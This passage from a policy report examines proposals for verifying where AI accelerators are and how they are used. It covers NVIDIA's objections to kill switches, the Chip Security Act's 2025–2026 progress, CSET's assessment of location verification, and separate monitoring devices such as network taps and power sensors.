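Supporters of chip controls sometimes point out that people accept phones with a remote-wipe feature. NVIDIA replies that phone owners choose to use that feature. The company compares a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the customer's parking brake.

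#### How far the replies go

One reply is that a verification mechanism differs from a hidden switch. If a chip only reports its location, and the public knows it does, an intruder has nothing to trigger. This addresses the most serious part of NVIDIA's objection, although a foreign customer might still regard a compulsory location report as the "spyware" in the post's title.

Open designs also remove one of Clipper's faults, which was that its encryption method was classified and outsiders could not examine it properly. Petrie and colleagues want every party to be able to audit the guarantee processor. But people would still have to decide who should hold the signing keys, and buyers would still have to check that the silicon matches the published design, a problem discussed earlier.

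A third reply is that NVIDIA already ships closed, privileged firmware that only NVIDIA can sign. Petrie and Aarne quote a description of the GSP as having "full access to everything in the GPU". NVIDIA has also used firmware to restrict owners, through the cryptocurrency mining limit mentioned earlier. Anyone who stole the firmware signing key could already do great harm, so it is hard to maintain that GPUs contain no central point of failure. However, owners can normally decline new firmware and keep using the version they have. An expiring licence would take away that choice and so add a new danger.

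| NVIDIA's concern | Location check that only reports | Licence that can disable the chip |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider could shut down many chips | Does not apply | Applies fully |
| The added code could contain flaws | Applies, but the program can be small | Applies, and a flaw could stop the chip |
| Nobody could repair the mechanism | Applies only to parts fixed in silicon | Applies only to parts fixed in silicon |
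| The owner has no choice | Applies if the law requires the check | Applies |
| Foreign buyers would lose trust | Applies to some extent | Applies more strongly |

The distinction disappears if the chip acts on the result of a location check. If a chip stops working when it cannot reach an approved landmark, the landmark's operator can shut it down. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could contact landmarks anonymously, so that an operator could not single out one chip, and could accept landmarks run by several states. A law that required only location reports would avoid the strongest part of NVIDIA's objection, as long as the reports did not trigger an automatic shutdown.

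### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers have focused on location because smugglers have been taking restricted AI chips to China. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, his version gave exporters 180 days to add location verification to their chips and required them to report any diversion or tampering.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a more flexible version of the bill on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) links the bill's new urgency to the indictment a week earlier of a Supermicro co-founder accused of diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered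 chips sent abroad. The department chooses the kind of mechanism, which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic on-site audits.

The quoted provisions call for a reliable way to tell whether a chip has been diverted, not a way to disable it, so most of NVIDIA's argument against kill switches does not apply to them. The department could comply by relying on inspections, without adding any code to a chip. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced, as they should be to catch a dishonest owner.

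By 8 December 2026, the Act was not yet law but was in the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, along with two other bills on chip exports. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that on 9 December the bill was due before the House Rules Committee, with final votes in both chambers to follow.

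#### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who supports the Act and has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives privately responded to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

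Foster's account is only one side of a private conversation, but public evidence supports it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, quotes NVIDIA as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop", and says that working prototypes already run on H100s. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country they are in.

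A working prototype does not prove that a system can track chips worldwide. Trade associations want developers to validate the technology "at a global deployment scale" before the Act takes effect. The Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can validate a system at that scale without deploying it. A contributor to Tech Policy Press adds that a chip's location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore might serve an American company's regional customers, or an intermediary might be using it to train a model for a Chinese company. This is a good argument against treating location as proof of proper use, but a chip found in a forbidden country is still useful evidence of smuggling.

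Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs. A system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. TrendForce, summarising an earlier Reuters report on his plans, says that stopping unlicensed chips from starting would be technically harder than tracking them. NVIDIA's objection would apply much more strongly to this bill than to the Chip Security Act.

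#### CSET's assessment

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is the most detailed recent assessment of methods for verifying a chip's location. They judged each method by its accuracy, security and repeatability, and by whether others could verify its results. They favored timing messages between chips and landmark servers, supplemented by physical inspections. Inspections alone would become too expensive as the number of chips grew.

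CSET concludes that the system would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would help officials mainly by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. It also warns that location verification has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

A failed location check can be a valuable lead even if it doesn't prove that a chip was smuggled. Suppose that a country's companies export a million chips, smugglers divert 2,000 of them, and all the smuggled chips fail the check, as do 1% of the others because of faults and network delays. Officials would then have about 12,000 chips to investigate, and one in six would be smuggled, compared with one in 500 if they inspected chips at random. But if chips shut themselves down after failing the check, five out of six shutdowns would affect honest owners.

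CSET recommends letting companies try different methods before the government settles on one. It also wants a single body to track where each chip should be, even if the chip's owner changes, and a certified third party to run the landmark servers. This arrangement would reduce the chip designers' conflicts of interest, but the third party's servers would become an attractive target.

### Separate hardware for verification

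A location check can rely on an accelerator's existing security processor, but verifying a treaty on how states train AI models would require much more evidence from the chip. If the same chip runs the workload and checks it, a permanent flaw in its security processor could make all its reports untrustworthy. Baker and colleagues list this among the main disadvantages of relying on built-in features, since states might have to replace insecure AI chips. They also consider trusting the suppliers a severe problem.

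One proposed alternative is to attach separate devices to the accelerators. A *network tap* would copy the data that chips exchange, and a small trusted cluster would check whether the data matched the workload the owner had declared. *Analog sensors*, such as power meters, would estimate how much computing the data centre had done. Physically secured chips would then check that the declared workloads were accurate and added up to that total. All parties to an agreement could examine these devices, and the designers could put security before speed.

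| | Security features in the AI chip | Separate devices |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence available | The most detailed view of what the chip does | Traffic between chips, or physical measurements |
| Whom the parties must trust | The chip's designer and manufacturer | The makers and inspectors of the devices |
| After a permanent flaw | Owners may have to replace the accelerators | Owners replace the devices |
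| Existing chips | Only if their security is good enough | Some versions can be retrofitted |
| Main extra costs | Redesigning each type of accelerator | Making, installing and guarding devices, and building trusted clusters |

A repair could cost far less if it meant replacing only the monitoring devices instead of the accelerators. If 100,000 accelerators cost $30,000 each and each had a $1,000 monitoring device, replacing the accelerators would cost $3 billion and replacing the devices would cost $100 million. These prices are illustrative, and the $100 million excludes the cost of installation and the trusted clusters.

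Separate devices could also be ready sooner than integrated designs, because they could be retrofitted without waiting years for new accelerators to replace old ones. Engineers would still have to develop the devices and install them in working data centres. Baker and colleagues add that the strongest kinds of network tap would need redesigned hardware next to the chip, which would reduce this advantage.

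Sealing accelerators into tamper-proof enclosures would make them more expensive to maintain. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware problems caused most of the unexpected ones. If about 300 of the interruptions were faults that required somebody to open the enclosure, each GPU would have about 0.13 such faults a year. The chance of needing a repair within a year would then be 12% for a sealed box with one GPU, 64% for a box of eight and almost 100% for a rack of 72. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so a sealed system could keep working after a few failures. They think it would typically be acceptable for all the added hardware to increase a data centre's cost by 1–2%, or by about 5% if regulations required it.

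Baker and colleagues propose that states combine built-in features, network taps and sensors with whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, so that a violator would have to defeat all of them. They urge caution with any mechanism that can also disable chips, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each use of it. The methods that rely on people need no new hardware, so states could start with those while engineers build and test the devices.
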